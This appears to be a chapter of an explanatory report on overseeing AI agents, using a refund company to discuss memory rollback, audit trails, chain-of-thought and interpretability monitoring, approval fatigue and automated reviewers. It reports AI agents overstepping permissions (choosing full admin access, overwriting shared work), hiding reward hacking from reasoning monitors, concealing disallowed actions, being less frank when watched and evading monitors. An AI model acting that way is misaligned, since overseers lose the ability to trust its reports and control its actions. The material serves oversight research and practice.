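To make a memory reversible, the company has to keep dated copies and the raw history the agent drew its lessons from. If a mistake gets in, the company can then rebuild the notes without it. In Cerruti and colleagues' tests, rebuilding from the full history every few updates reduced unauthorised actions from 28% to 4%. But timing mattered. In one small test, the rate was 2.5% when the rebuild came after the last misleading messages, and 48% when two ordinary updates followed the rebuild. Wang and colleagues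 had their agent discard its lessons after every task and work them out again from the raw records. This did better than storing the lessons alone in all nine of their comparisons.

Finally, the company should test the agent with the memory it will use. It could copy the memory each night and run the agent with that copy on 2,000 past requests, accepting up to 12 errors as before. If those requests included the usual 16 late ones, the false rule would raise the number of errors from about 10 to about 26, and the company would find it after one day instead of five. Some of the requests should be slight variations on remembered cases, since Meng, Tang and colleagues (2026) found in *When Correct Memory Goes Wrong* that agents can misuse an accurate memory when the question changes.

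Nightly tests can't do the same for severe errors, because showing that the agent meets that limit takes 1.5 million requests. If every change to its memory makes it a new agent, the count starts again each morning. The company can avoid this only by ensuring that nothing in the notes can lead to a severe error. For example, if the agent's account can't open payment records, a false memory of having permission to open them will do no harm.

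## What an audit trail must show

The refund company could trace its 40 late refunds to their cause because the agent had written its false rule in a note. If the agent had since rewritten its notes and nobody had kept a copy, the company would have known that it had lost the money but not why.

An audit trail is a record from which someone else can reconstruct what an agent did, on whose authority and with what information. A stranger has to be able to understand it, because the clerk who set up the agent may have left by the time a customer's lawyer asks questions. *Loss of Oversight*, a UK AISI report by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues that draws on 25 expert interviews, divides AI oversight into auditing models before deployment, monitoring them in use and investigating incidents afterwards. Investigators depend most on the trail because they start work after the incident.

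### Reconstructing one refund

Suppose a customer asks for $200 back on day 46, the agent pays, and an auditor looks into the payment some months later.

| What the auditor must establish | What the record should contain |
|---|---|
| The instruction | The customer's message, and the company's instructions to the agent as they stood that day |
| The authority | The rule or approval that allowed this payment, who gave it and what it covered |
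| The information | The order details, notes and tool results that the agent received |
| The action | The exact command: amount, destination and time |
| The effect | The payment system's confirmation, and any later complaint or reversal |
| The versions | The model, tools, permissions and copy of the memory in use |

*Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues, 2026) calls for much the same in power grids and communication networks, including traceable tool use, versioned policies and documented changes to memory.

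An ordinary software log might record only "$200 refunded to original card, 14:02". The auditor can work out from this that the payment broke the 30-day rule, but not whether a manager had approved it, the agent had misread a date, or the agent had relied on the false note. The company would need to respond differently in each case.

Authority is easy to leave out of an audit trail because a payment can go through without a record of who approved it. It is also easy to record wrongly. When the agent in the earlier example used a supervisor's password to pay $400, the payment system would have recorded the supervisor as the approver. The agent therefore needs its own login, and each payment should reference a specific approval.

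The company should save the information the agent received, not only a link to its source. If a courier's page read "delivered" on Tuesday and "lost" on Friday, the auditor needs Tuesday's version to judge a decision the agent made on Tuesday.

### What a log of actions can settle

A log of actions is the firmest evidence of what happened, provided that the agent can't edit it. Preventing edits guards against deliberate concealment as well as accidents. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, written for the Anthropic team that studies what goes on inside models, mentions attempts by AI systems to cover up disallowed actions.

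Engineers can make a log tamper-evident by giving each entry a fingerprint, a short code calculated from the entry and the previous fingerprint. If someone changes an entry, the fingerprints from that point on no longer match the contents. Someone who controls the whole log could recalculate them all, so the company should send the latest fingerprint to an outside party every day.

To find actions that were never logged, the company has to compare the log with a separate record, because fingerprints don't help find them. If the bank paid 1,000 refunds on Tuesday and the log contains 998, two refunds are missing from the log. A leak of payment records doesn't appear on a bank statement, so to find leaks the company has to compare the log with the database's own list of who opened which records.

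The log should include blocked attempts as well as completed actions. Otherwise an agent that tries to open payment records every day and fails will look the same as one that never tries. Even a complete log doesn't establish why the agent did something, so the auditor needs other evidence of its reasons.

### The agent's own account

An agent's explanation of why it did something deserves little weight by itself, though asking for one is the easiest way to find out. An agent without memory of the decision can only read the log and infer a plausible reason, as an outsider would. An agent that still has the decision in its context may be less frank about it if it expects an audience, as Mythos 5 was.

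Al-Refai and colleagues distinguish stories that merely rationalise an outcome from explanations that provide testable evidence. An agent's account can become such an explanation if somebody tests it.

Suppose the agent says it paid the late refund because of its note. The company restores all the information the agent had, then reruns the decision 20 times with the note and 20 times without it. If the agent pays 19 times with the note and once without it, the note very probably made the difference. If it pays 19 times either way, the explanation is wrong or incomplete.

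UK AISI's replays of the attack on a stranger's software worked roughly this way, and they were possible only because the researchers had the summary Mythos 5 was working from. A replay also needs the same version of the model, so the company should find out how long the developer will keep that version available. Once it is withdrawn, the company can no longer run replays, which are the best test of any explanation.

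### How far written reasoning can be relied on

Many models write out their reasoning, called the chain of thought, before they act. This text dates from the time of the decision, unlike an explanation given afterwards. If the refund agent wrote, "Past 30 days, but my notes allow good reasons", the auditor could quickly find the cause.

*Monitoring Monitorability* reports that monitors which read an agent's reasoning outperformed monitors that saw only its actions, and that longer reasoning was typically easier to monitor. But Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) had already warned in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that monitoring the reasoning misses some misbehaviour and may be fragile.

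An audit trail can fail to show why a model made a decision, because the model can reach the decision without writing its reasons down or can control what it writes. Models are getting better at both. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening. The accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* by Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), adds that some are weakening faster than AISI expected.

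AISI measured unwritten reasoning by giving models mathematics problems and allowing no written working. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student an estimated 40 minutes. The limit for models tested earlier was about six minutes. Mathematics and refunds are difficult in different ways, but a clerk settles most refunds in a few minutes, so the company shouldn't assume that its agent has to write out its reasoning to decide one.

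The institute also told models to leave particular content out of their reasoning. Recent models did this better than older ones, but still had difficulty keeping it up over tens of thousands of words. The institute does not report how often models leave content out in ordinary use, without such instructions. In simulated tests, recent models also got past monitors more often than earlier ones.

The evidence was more reassuring in March 2026, when OpenAI reported that models were surprisingly bad at controlling their written reasoning and became worse at it with more post-training, the training that follows a model's initial learning from text. In November, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Wang et al., 2026) found that this control can increase with reinforcement learning, a form of post-training that rewards good results, and with training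 on text generated by other models. It also found that models reason better without writing when the underlying model is better at predicting text, which developers are already trying to improve. Wang and colleagues call controlling written reasoning and reasoning without writing imperfect proxies for how easy a model is to monitor, but they expect monitoring through written reasoning to get harder as models become more intelligent.

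Developers can also spoil the evidence by accident. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, separate from any production model, in which Google mistakenly applied a penalty for reward hacking to the model's written reasoning as well. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the results:

| Measure | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Hacking-related words in the reasoning | Down 61% |
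| Features of the solutions associated with hacking | Up 26% |
| Share of hacks the model did not mention | From 11.2% to 36.4% |

An auditor who counted mentions of cheating would have concluded that cheating was decreasing when it was increasing. If the 26% rise is a fair measure of how much more the model cheated, the number of times it cheated without mentioning it roughly quadrupled. In a comparable run where the training process no longer had access to the reasoning, mentions of cheating stayed about constant, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the decline in mentions.

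Anthropic, like Google, has done this. *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes a technical error that exposed about 8% of a Claude model's chains of thought to the part of training that assigns rewards. The error went unnoticed for a long time and affected three models. The exposure makes the models' reasoning weaker evidence, though it doesn't prove that they learned to hide anything.

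The damage may be partly repairable. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe extra training that rewards a model when its reasoning is informative about its output. They tried it on three models whose reasoning had become less monitorable, and it helped all three. The training doesn't use a monitor, so it doesn't teach a model to write reasoning that satisfies one. It's unclear whether it would work as well on the largest commercial models.

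For now, written reasoning is much better for showing that an agent did something wrong than for showing that it didn't. If the refund agent writes that it is about to use someone else's password, the company should believe it, but the company learns little from the absence of such a statement. The company may not even have the full text, since several developers give customers only a summary of a model's reasoning.

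### Readings of a model's internal activity

A model's reasoning consists of numbers passing through its layers, whether or not it writes anything. Researchers can record those numbers and try to translate them into words. Lindsey says this work is urgent, and one reason he gives is the decline of written reasoning. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

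One such tool is the Jacobian lens. A Jacobian is a table of how much each output would change if each input changed slightly. The lens averages many of these tables to estimate which words a pattern of internal activity makes the model more likely to produce. A reading taken when the refund agent decided to pay might include "manager" and "exception", even if neither word appeared in its written reasoning.

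The readings are noisy. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, explain that the average includes some text positions so noisy that they corrupt it. Their improved lens sorts internal activity into groups, fits a separate table to each, and mostly discards the groups that give poor readings. It also filters out spurious words. In their tests, it found the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably, although they present the work as preliminary.

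Anthropic already bases some of its monitors on tools that put a model's internal activity into words, but Lindsey's team considers these tools not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. A complete account of how a model works has also proved difficult to obtain. Without one, an investigator who finds "exception" in a reading can't be sure that the idea affected the decision. If a reading shows nothing suspicious, the tool may still have missed something.

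These readings are most useful in investigations, where they can suggest what to test in a replay. A company that rents its model from a developer can't take them itself. The developer can often recreate the internal activity by running the saved text through the same version of the model, which is one more reason to save the text.

### How many logs to read

The company won't pay someone to read 1,000 logs a day, so it has to choose which ones to read. By the rule of three, a reader needs about 1,500 randomly chosen logs for a 95% chance of seeing a fault that occurs once in 500 requests. At 20 logs a day, that takes 75 days, during which about 150 such faults occur.

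| Logs read each day | Days to a 95% chance of seeing the fault | Faults by then |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 75 | 150 |
| 100 | 15 | 30 |
| 500 | 3 | 6 |
| 1,000 | 1.5 | 3 |

The number of faults in the last column depends only on the share of logs read. A rarer fault takes longer to find but does its damage more slowly, and the two effects cancel:

**faults before a 95% chance of seeing one ≈ 3 ÷ share of logs read**

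At $200 each, 150 routine errors cost $30,000, which the company could survive. But if severe errors occur at the company's limit of two per million, a reviewer reading 20 logs a day would need 205 years to have a 95% chance of seeing one.

If the reader notices only half of the faults in the entries she reads, the 75 days become 150 and the 150 faults become 300. A late refund, for example, looks ordinary in a log that omits the purchase date.

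The company can find faults sooner if it knows where to look. Suppose all of these faults, two a day, occur among the 50 disputed requests. If the reader takes her 20 logs a day from those, she needs to read about 73, which takes less than four days. Only about seven faults occur in that time. But she would then miss any fault in the other requests, so she should still choose a few of her logs at random from all requests.

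Software can check every log for faults that someone has thought to define. In the five days before a clerk noticed the late refunds, a random sample of 20 logs a day would have had about a 55% chance of including at least one of the 40. A program that looked for payments after day 30 without a matching approval would have found the first one immediately, if the log recorded both the date and the approval.

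### What flight recorders have that agent logs lack

An airliner carries one recorder for flight data, such as speed and the position of the controls, and another for sound in the cockpit. The flight data is like a log of an agent's actions and information. The voice recording is more like an agent's written reasoning, since it captures the pilots' thinking only when they speak and misses a bad decision made silently.

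Air crash investigators rarely rely on the flight data recorder or the cockpit voice recorder alone. They compare the recordings with each other, with the wreckage and with radar, and they may fly the same sequence in a simulator. They usually work for a public body that aims to prevent the next accident rather than assign blame, so the airline is not the only judge of its own records. Most companies that investigate an AI agent have no comparable outside body to review their records.

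Logs must also be kept long enough to be available when an investigator needs them. In January 2024, a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines Boeing 737 in flight. The aircraft landed safely, but its voice recorder kept only two hours and nobody switched it off in time, so it recorded over the event. Congress has since required recorders that keep 25 hours. The refund company could make the same mistake by keeping detailed logs for only a month when customers have three months to dispute a payment.

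Many airlines run software over the data from ordinary flights to find hard landings and unstable approaches, much as the refund company can search all its logs for late payments.

### What the law requires

The main legal duty to keep AI logs comes from the EU's AI Act and covers only systems the Act classes as high-risk, such as those used to screen job applicants or assess people's creditworthiness. Article 12 requires these systems to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, so that people can identify risks, notice substantial changes and monitor how the systems operate. The companies that supply and use the systems must keep the logs they control for a suitable period of at least six months, unless another law provides otherwise.

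These duties were to apply from 2 August 2026, but EU lawmakers agreed that year to postpone them. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for the uses the Act lists, such as hiring and credit, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that have their own safety rules, such as medical devices.

The Act sets a detailed minimum for what log entries must contain, but only for systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features. Most high-risk systems have no such minimum, so a company could probably satisfy the wording of Article 12 and still find, after an incident, that it had no record of who authorised what.

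Six months may also be too short. *Suspicious Minds* (O'Keefe and Winter, 2026), written in mid-November, mentions that independent researchers had only recently discovered a May attack by OpenAI agents on RubyGems, a service for sharing software. By mid-November, logs kept for exactly six months would have been about to disappear.

An agent that handles ordinary retail refunds is almost certainly not high-risk under the Act. If it can access card details, the payment card industry's security standard, PCI DSS, is more relevant. The standard, which applies by contract rather than by law, requires companies to log individual access to cardholder data and keep those logs for at least 12 months.

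However, logs that contain customers' messages are personal data, and data-protection law bars European companies from keeping them longer than they need to. The refund company might keep full logs until the time for disputes and claims has passed, then keep only the amounts, approvals and version numbers.

### Does accuracy matter more than explanation?

The philosopher Alex John London argued in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019) that people ask too much of AI when they insist on explanations. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for decades before anyone knew how it worked, and they still prescribe lithium for bipolar disorder without a settled explanation of why it helps. They are right to, because trials have shown that both drugs work. Plausible theories have often misled doctors, so London would rather have a system whose accuracy has been carefully verified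 for a particular use than a less accurate one that can be explained.

This argument is quite persuasive for refunds. If a company handles 1,000 requests a day, and an agent that nobody can explain makes two errors while an agent that anyone can explain makes eight, choosing the explainable one means six more errors a day for the company and its customers.

But a model's accuracy on past cases can mislead when the model is used for a different purpose. In an example from Rich Caruana and colleagues, a model trained on hospital records learned that pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die. This was true in the records because hospitals had sent those patients straight to intensive care. A hospital that used the model to decide whom to send home would have put patients with asthma in danger. The researchers found the problem because they could read the model's rules.

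An agent's good average record also doesn't help a customer who was wrongly refused a refund. O'Keefe and Winter argue that AI that nobody can monitor undermines accountability, and European law already gives some weight to this concern. In 2025 the EU's Court of Justice considered the case of an Austrian woman who had been refused a mobile phone contract after an automated credit check. It ruled that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. Being refused a $30 refund might not be serious enough to give a customer the same right, but she could still reasonably want to know which rule the agent applied.

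London's argument is about how a system works inside, so it barely weakens the case for an audit trail. Researchers could test aspirin without understanding how it worked because they recorded who took it, how much and what happened next. The refund company needs the same sort of record to know its agent's error rate. It can require every row of the auditor's table without a full explanation of the model.

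His argument is weakest for severe errors, because it depends on verified accuracy and the company can't verify an error rate of two in a million. If payment records leak, a good audit trail gives the company a fair chance of finding and closing the route they took. Without that trail, the company has to shut the agent down or wait for a second leak.

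## What supervision catches, and when it can be reduced

A good audit trail lets the refund company close the route a leak took, but only after the records have leaked. Supervision is supposed to prevent the leak. Its value depends on the share of harmful actions it catches. The company has so far assumed that its clerk stops half of them, but that figure was invented. When Anthropic had people tested on a different kind of work, they stopped 13.6%.

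### Five forms of supervision

| Form | At the refund company | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Approving each action | A clerk releases every payment | 1,000 similar decisions a day |
| Approving plans | A clerk reads how the agent means to handle a batch of disputes, then lets it proceed | The agent may depart from the plan |
| Watching, with power to interrupt | A clerk follows the queue on a screen and can halt it | A payment takes seconds |
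| Automated review | A second AI model checks each payment before it goes out | It may make the same mistakes as the agent |
| Checking afterwards | A clerk reads a sample of the logs | Nobody can take back a leaked record |

A company can combine these, and the choice depends mostly on timing. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, lists ways that systems of agents can fail, including oversight that becomes overloaded before people can intervene. A single fast agent can cause the same problem. If the refund agent pays within seconds, a clerk watching it can't stop the first wrong refund, though she may stop the next forty.

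### How programmers supervise their agents

Most of what is known about supervision in practice comes from coding. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed millions of interactions with its models, many of them through its coding agent, Claude Code. At the time, Claude Code asked for approval before each action unless the user changed the settings.

People with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run with full auto-approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Interruptions also became more common with experience, rising from 5% of turns to about 9%. A turn is the stretch of work between the agent starting and stopping.

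Anthropic thinks that experienced users still supervise, but in a different way. That is plausible, since someone who approves every step has little reason to interrupt. But there are other explanations. Experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more correction. New users approve each action partly because that is the product's default. And software is unusually easy to supervise, because a programmer can run the code and see whether it works.

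Anthropic used its own model, Claude, to infer from the sessions why users interrupted, and the reasons it found were also fairly mundane. In about a third of cases, users were supplying missing technical context or a correction, and in 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. None of the common reasons was specifically to stop something dangerous, so a rise in interruptions is weak evidence that people are catching more harm.

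Anthropic also looked at agents that other companies had built on its models. It found signs of human involvement in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on complex ones. Both figures are probably too high, because the AI model that classified the actions sometimes mislabeled them as involving a human. Only 0.8% of actions appeared irreversible, which is reassuring about agents in general but doesn't much help a company whose main fear is a single irreversible action.

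Agents start some of the supervision themselves by stopping to ask questions. Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and on the most complex tasks it stopped to ask more often than users interrupted it. Anthropic acknowledges that it may not be stopping at the right moments.

### The "deployment overhang"

Anthropic concludes from these data that models can handle more autonomy than people give them, which it calls a "deployment overhang." The longest 0.1% of turns in Claude Code grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026. They grew smoothly, without a jump at each new model, as though users were slowly catching up with what existing models could do. Among Anthropic's staff, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December, while human interventions fell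 from 5.4 to 3.3 per session.

Anthropic also compares its longest turns with METR's estimate that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete tasks of nearly five hours with a 50% success rate. The comparison shows very little, because METR's five hours is how long the task would take a person, while Anthropic's 42 minutes is how long the agent ran. An agent could easily do five hours of human work in 42 minutes, in which case there would be no gap. Anthropic accepts that the two figures are not directly comparable. The typical turn stayed at about 45 seconds.

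The claim may still be true for some work, such as requests that an agent almost never gets wrong, but those who make it have a commercial interest in it. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* notes that OpenAI and Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, make similar arguments.

People sometimes turn off approval because they are tired of clicking or because nothing terrible has happened yet, so growing use of agents without approval doesn't show that the trust is justified. By the rule of three, a programmer who has had 750 sessions without a disaster can rule out only a disaster rate above one in 250 sessions, which is high if the disaster is a deleted database. Programmers who lost a database may have stopped using the agent, so they would be missing from the group with 750 sessions.

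### What 1,053 testers let through

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment testing whether people catch an agent's dangerous actions. An outside research firm hired 1,053 testers for what they understood to be a coding study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not for what. Partway through each session, one of the agent's permission requests showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The firm recorded whether the tester approved the dangerous command, which was never run.

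The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. An automated reviewer, which Anthropic calls auto mode, blocked 937 of them, or 89%.

Early in a session, people stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands, but after 50 or more prompts they stopped about 5%. The automated reviewer's rate stayed flat.

The usual name for this is approval fatigue. It is consistent with Anthropic's finding that, outside the experiment, users approve 97% of permission prompts. That figure alone doesn't show inattention, because an agent that proposes sensible actions 97% of the time deserves a 97% approval rate. The planted commands in the experiment show that many people were not reading.

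People do seem to read plans. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for approval, compared with 3% of single permission requests. Many of those rejections are surely about taste, such as wanting the work done in another order, so the 39% doesn't show how often people catch harmful plans. Still, a clerk at the refund company might look harder at one page on how the agent proposes to handle this week's disputes than at 250 separate payments.

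There are good reasons to be careful with the 13.6% figure. Anthropic published it to support making auto mode the default, and the result is very convenient for that purpose. The testers worked in an artificial set-up with nothing of their own to lose, so they may have checked less carefully than a programmer about to wipe her own project or a clerk who has to answer to her employer for the money. The experiment also measured only one dangerous command per person, in one kind of work. The testers knew they were being evaluated, though, which should have made them more attentive if it had any effect.

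The testers did worse on the commands that the automated reviewer missed, where the company would most want a second opinion. They stopped only six of those 116 commands (5%), compared with 15% of the ones the reviewer caught. Adding a person to the automated reviewer would therefore have raised the total caught from 937 to 943.

### How good is the automated reviewer?

Auto mode puts a second AI model between the agent and its tools. Harmless actions, such as reading a file, skip the check. A fast filter clears or flags every other action, erring towards flagging, and a slower stage then reasons about the flagged ones. The second model receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't sway its decision. If it blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session, a person takes over.

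In one case inside Anthropic, someone asked for read-only access to billing data, and the agent chose a role with full administrative control. The reviewer blocked it.

The system did worse than 89% on real mistakes. In March, Anthropic tested it on 52 real cases in which a coding agent had gone beyond what its user wanted, and it missed 17% of them. With so few cases, the true miss rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. Anthropic's staff had also noticed all 52 cases themselves, so the sample leaves out any that went unnoticed.

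In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer recognised the danger but misjudged what the user had agreed to. For example, a user asked the agent to clean up a proposed code change, and the reviewer took this as consent to overwrite shared work. The refund company should expect the same mistake wherever a manager's approval covers less than it appears to.

Stricter settings would catch more. The fast filter alone missed only 6.6% of the 52 cases, but it blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, while the full system blocked 0.4%. At 1,000 harmless actions a day, the filter alone would raise 85 false alarms and the full system four.

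Most of the later tests come from Anthropic or from firms working with it:

| Test | Result | Reason for caution |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research planted attacks in records of coding work | Misses fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic strengthened the reviewer | Artificial attacks, partly ones Anthropic had seen |
| Trajectory Labs tried 720 times to hijack the agent through text it read | No attack succeeded | 72 scenarios, each run ten times |
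| Anthropic graded real sessions that its safety system had flagged | Serious unrequested harm in 2.4% with auto mode, 6.3% with manual approval | Users chose their own mode, and an AI model did the grading |

The reviewer contributed only a little to the second result, which looks the most impressive. Without a reviewer, only 0.09% of attacks on average succeeded against the same company's latest models. Also, if the ten runs of a scenario tend to end the same way, the test is worth closer to 72 independent trials than 720. By the rule of three, the attack success rate could then be up to about 4%.

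*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports the first independent evaluation of Anthropic's reviewer, run in April. It used requests that deliberately left unclear what the user had authorised, the kind of case where Anthropic had found the reviewer weakest. The resulting miss rate is a better guide to what happens when instructions are vague, but it can't stand in for the rate in daily work because the cases were picked for their difficulty.

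Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, agrees that automated review is better than asking people to click "OK" every few steps. But he notes that it still let through 11% of the dangerous commands, and he wants more independent confirmation of its results against hijacking. He suggests, for example, that a malicious software package might get past any such reviewer if its instructions look like an ordinary step in running the tests. He would rather run agents without access to data or tools that could do harm, which matches the earlier advice to the refund company about payment records.

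Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* now lists auto mode as the default for new sessions in the terminal and in a popular code editor, so few users will weigh any of this before they start. For high-stakes changes to live systems, Anthropic still recommends that users review the agent's actions themselves. That advice assumes users will review carefully, but the experiment suggests that few still do after 50 prompts.

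### Does supervising make people worse at it?

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the underlying problem in 1983 as an irony of automation. The more a machine does by itself, the less practice its operators get and the less they know about what it is doing at any moment. They are then least ready to step in on the rare occasions when they have to.

At the refund company, a clerk who used to decide every request now clicks to approve the agent's decisions. After a year, she may not clearly remember how refunds on gift-card orders work, and a clerk hired after the agent was introduced may never have learned.

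Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) apply this to AI agents in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* and argue that "oversight degrades the overseer". The supervisor has to follow a long, fast stream of actions and judge each one as an expert would, while the agent takes over the work that maintained her expertise. They also fear a feedback loop. Developers train models partly on what users approve, and tired users approve whatever sounds confident and is easy to skim. Training could therefore favour agents that produce more of it, which would make supervision even worse.

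The loop is possible, but nobody has yet measured it in agents. The evidence for lost skill is also rather indirect, since it includes self-reports from programmers and a study of brain activity in people writing essays with AI. The fall from 17% to 5% among Anthropic's testers doesn't establish lost skill either, because it happened within one session. It looks like boredom or habit, which a night's sleep might cure, whereas lost skill would persist.

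Mitchell and colleagues collect remedies for both problems. For fatigue, they suggest enforced breaks, rotating people between tasks, and reviewing related actions in batches. To keep their skills, people should regularly do the job without the agent. The clerk could also record her own decision on a disputed request before she sees the agent's, so that she has to think about it. Nobody who benefits from quick approvals, such as a clerk with a target for refunds per hour, should supervise the agent.

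The most useful remedy is probably the canary, a known error that the company plants to see whether the reviewer catches it. Suppose the refund company adds ten false refunds to each day's queue and uses software to stop the money from leaving. If the clerk catches 41 of the 300 she sees over 30 days, her catch rate is about 14%, and the company can be fairly sure that the true rate is between 10% and 18%. At $2 per review, this costs $20 a day, and the company can use its own figure instead of one from a coding experiment.

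Mitchell and colleagues admit that using canaries to measure reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance, and that people may start to focus on scoring well. A clerk who knows about the planted errors may look for those and miss other kinds.

The best reply to their argument is that people will adapt. People learned roughly how far to trust search engines, and their habits with agents in 2026 may be temporary because agents are new. The rise in interruptions among experienced Claude Code users somewhat supports this. Mitchell and her co-authors answer that a search engine returns a page for the user to judge, while an agent asks the user to authorise an action in the middle of a plan. They add that agents are changing faster than people can adjust.

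People have adapted, but not clearly for the better. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions began with permission checks switched off, and nearly half of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some commands skip approval. Most of those rules were loose enough to allow almost anything. If this is how people adapt, there is a stronger case for using canaries and breaks than for waiting.

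### Can one model check another?

An automated reviewer doesn't get bored, but it may make the same mistakes as the agent. Small models and coding agents have shown this tendency, as have larger models acting as judges.

*Taxi* (Dar, 2026) analyses four agents, built on models from Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek, that judged whether 2,737 warnings from a security scanner were real. All four misjudged the same 574 warnings, compared with about 120 expected if each had erred independently at its own rate. Nearly half of the 574 came from a single software project in which the benchmark's answers look doubtful. Without that project, all four misjudged the same 309 warnings, compared with about 65 expected, so the ratio is almost the same.

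Adding more models helps less than their number suggests, because their errors are correlated. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. All nine disagreed with the majority of 100 human annotators on 51 of 1,000 items, though fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39. Under the correction Bara uses for repeated tests, the nine models count as 9 ÷ (1 + 0.39 × 8), or about 2.2, independent votes. When all nine agreed, they were right 91% of the time, and the panel as a whole did no better than its best member.

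Human annotators also disagreed on some of these sentences, but Kohli found that shared difficulty explained only a small part of the shortfall. People make mistakes in common too, but apparently fewer than models do. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an error correlation of 0.77 among three leading models, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters.

A different model makes a better reviewer than a copy of the model being reviewed. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) finds that repeated judgements from one model are nearly identical, while judgements from different models overlap less, though still substantially.

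The cost to a company is easiest to see with two agents. In *Harnessing Disagreement* (2026), two agents triaged about 82,000 cases, and each was wrong about a fifth of the time. One might expect the second to catch four-fifths of the first one's errors. But both were wrong in 13.4% of cases, and the first was wrong in 19.3%, so

**share of the first agent's errors that the second got right = 1 − 13.4 ÷ 19.3 = 31%**

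The two agents agreed on about nine in ten of the dangerous misses, meaning cases rated too low. A company that sends only disagreements to a person would never catch those misses.

A reviewer can be less like the agent if it sees different information and answers a different question. Auto mode's reviewer does not read the agent's reasoning, and Anthropic found that it did worse when it could. It also checks whether the user authorised the action, not whether the action is a good idea. A refund reviewer could likewise start from the order and the written approval without seeing the agent's notes. A false note about late returns that misled the agent could not then mislead the reviewer. Ordinary code that compares dates and order numbers does not share the models' tendencies, so it should do every check that someone can write as a rule.

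### The refund company's sum again

The company's rule was that removing review is cheaper when *r* > *p·c·L* + *q·c·S*. The review cost *r* is $2, a routine error costs *L* = $200 and a severe one *S* = $1,000,000. If the clerk is no better than Anthropic's testers, *c* is 0.136 and the condition becomes

**2 > 27.2*p* + 136,000*q***

Allotting $1 to each kind of error, as before, gives *p* below 3.7% and *q* below 7.4 in a million.

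| Catch rate | Limit on routine errors | Limit on severe errors, per million |
|---|---|---|
| 50%, as first assumed | 1% | 2 |
| 13.6%, the testers' average | 3.7% | 7.4 |
| 5%, the testers after 50 prompts | 10% | 20 |

The limits have loosened because the review was worth little, not because the agent became safer. At an error rate of 3.7%, the agent would make 37 routine errors a day, where the old limit allowed ten. Errors and review would cost the company about $14.70 per request, with or without the clerk, compared with $4 at the old limits. Meeting the new limits would show only that this clerk, reviewing in this way, isn't worth $2 a request, and not that the agent is ready to work alone.

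So the company should look for better review before it drops review altogether. Suppose an automated reviewer costs 3 cents per request, a made-up figure that includes a clerk's time spent on false alarms. The next table assumes an agent at the old limits, whose errors cost $4 per request if nobody stops them.

| Arrangement | Review | Errors that get through | Total per request |
|---|---|---|---|
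| No review | $0 | $4.00 | $4.00 |
| Clerk who catches 13.6% | $2.00 | $3.46 | $5.46 |
| Automated reviewer that catches 89% | $0.03 | $0.44 | $0.47 |
| The same reviewer plus the clerk, 89.6% together | $2.03 | $0.42 | $2.45 |
| Automated reviewer that catches 31% | $0.03 | $2.76 | $2.79 |

Nobody knows whether a rate measured on coding commands would carry over to refunds. But an automated reviewer is so cheap that it would be worth having even if it shared most of the agent's mistakes. Having the clerk click to approve every payment isn't worthwhile, because each click costs $2 and prevents only another 2 cents' worth of harm.

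The company could catch more errors by having the clerk review only the requests on which the agent is least confident. If she reviews all 1,000 requests in a day and tires as the testers did, she catches 17% of the errors in the first 50 and 5% of those in the other 950. With ten errors spread evenly over the day, she catches about 0.6 of them, at a cost of $2,000. If she reviews only the 50 requests with the lowest confidence, and these contain eight of the ten errors, as in the earlier example, she catches about 1.4 of them for $100. This depends on the agent's confidence being lower on the requests it is likely to get wrong, and for the most accurate agent in Princeton's tests, confidence was barely a guide to which requests those were.

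Severe errors need separate treatment. A reviewer that catches 89% of leaks would reduce them from two per million requests to about 0.2, but the company can test that rate only on leaks it has thought of and planted, and a real one may look different. Requiring a person's approval can still be worth the delay for errors this severe, if she is seldom asked. If the agent must ask a named manager before opening payment records, and she gets two such requests a month, she will probably read both.

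## Extending autonomy in steps and taking it back

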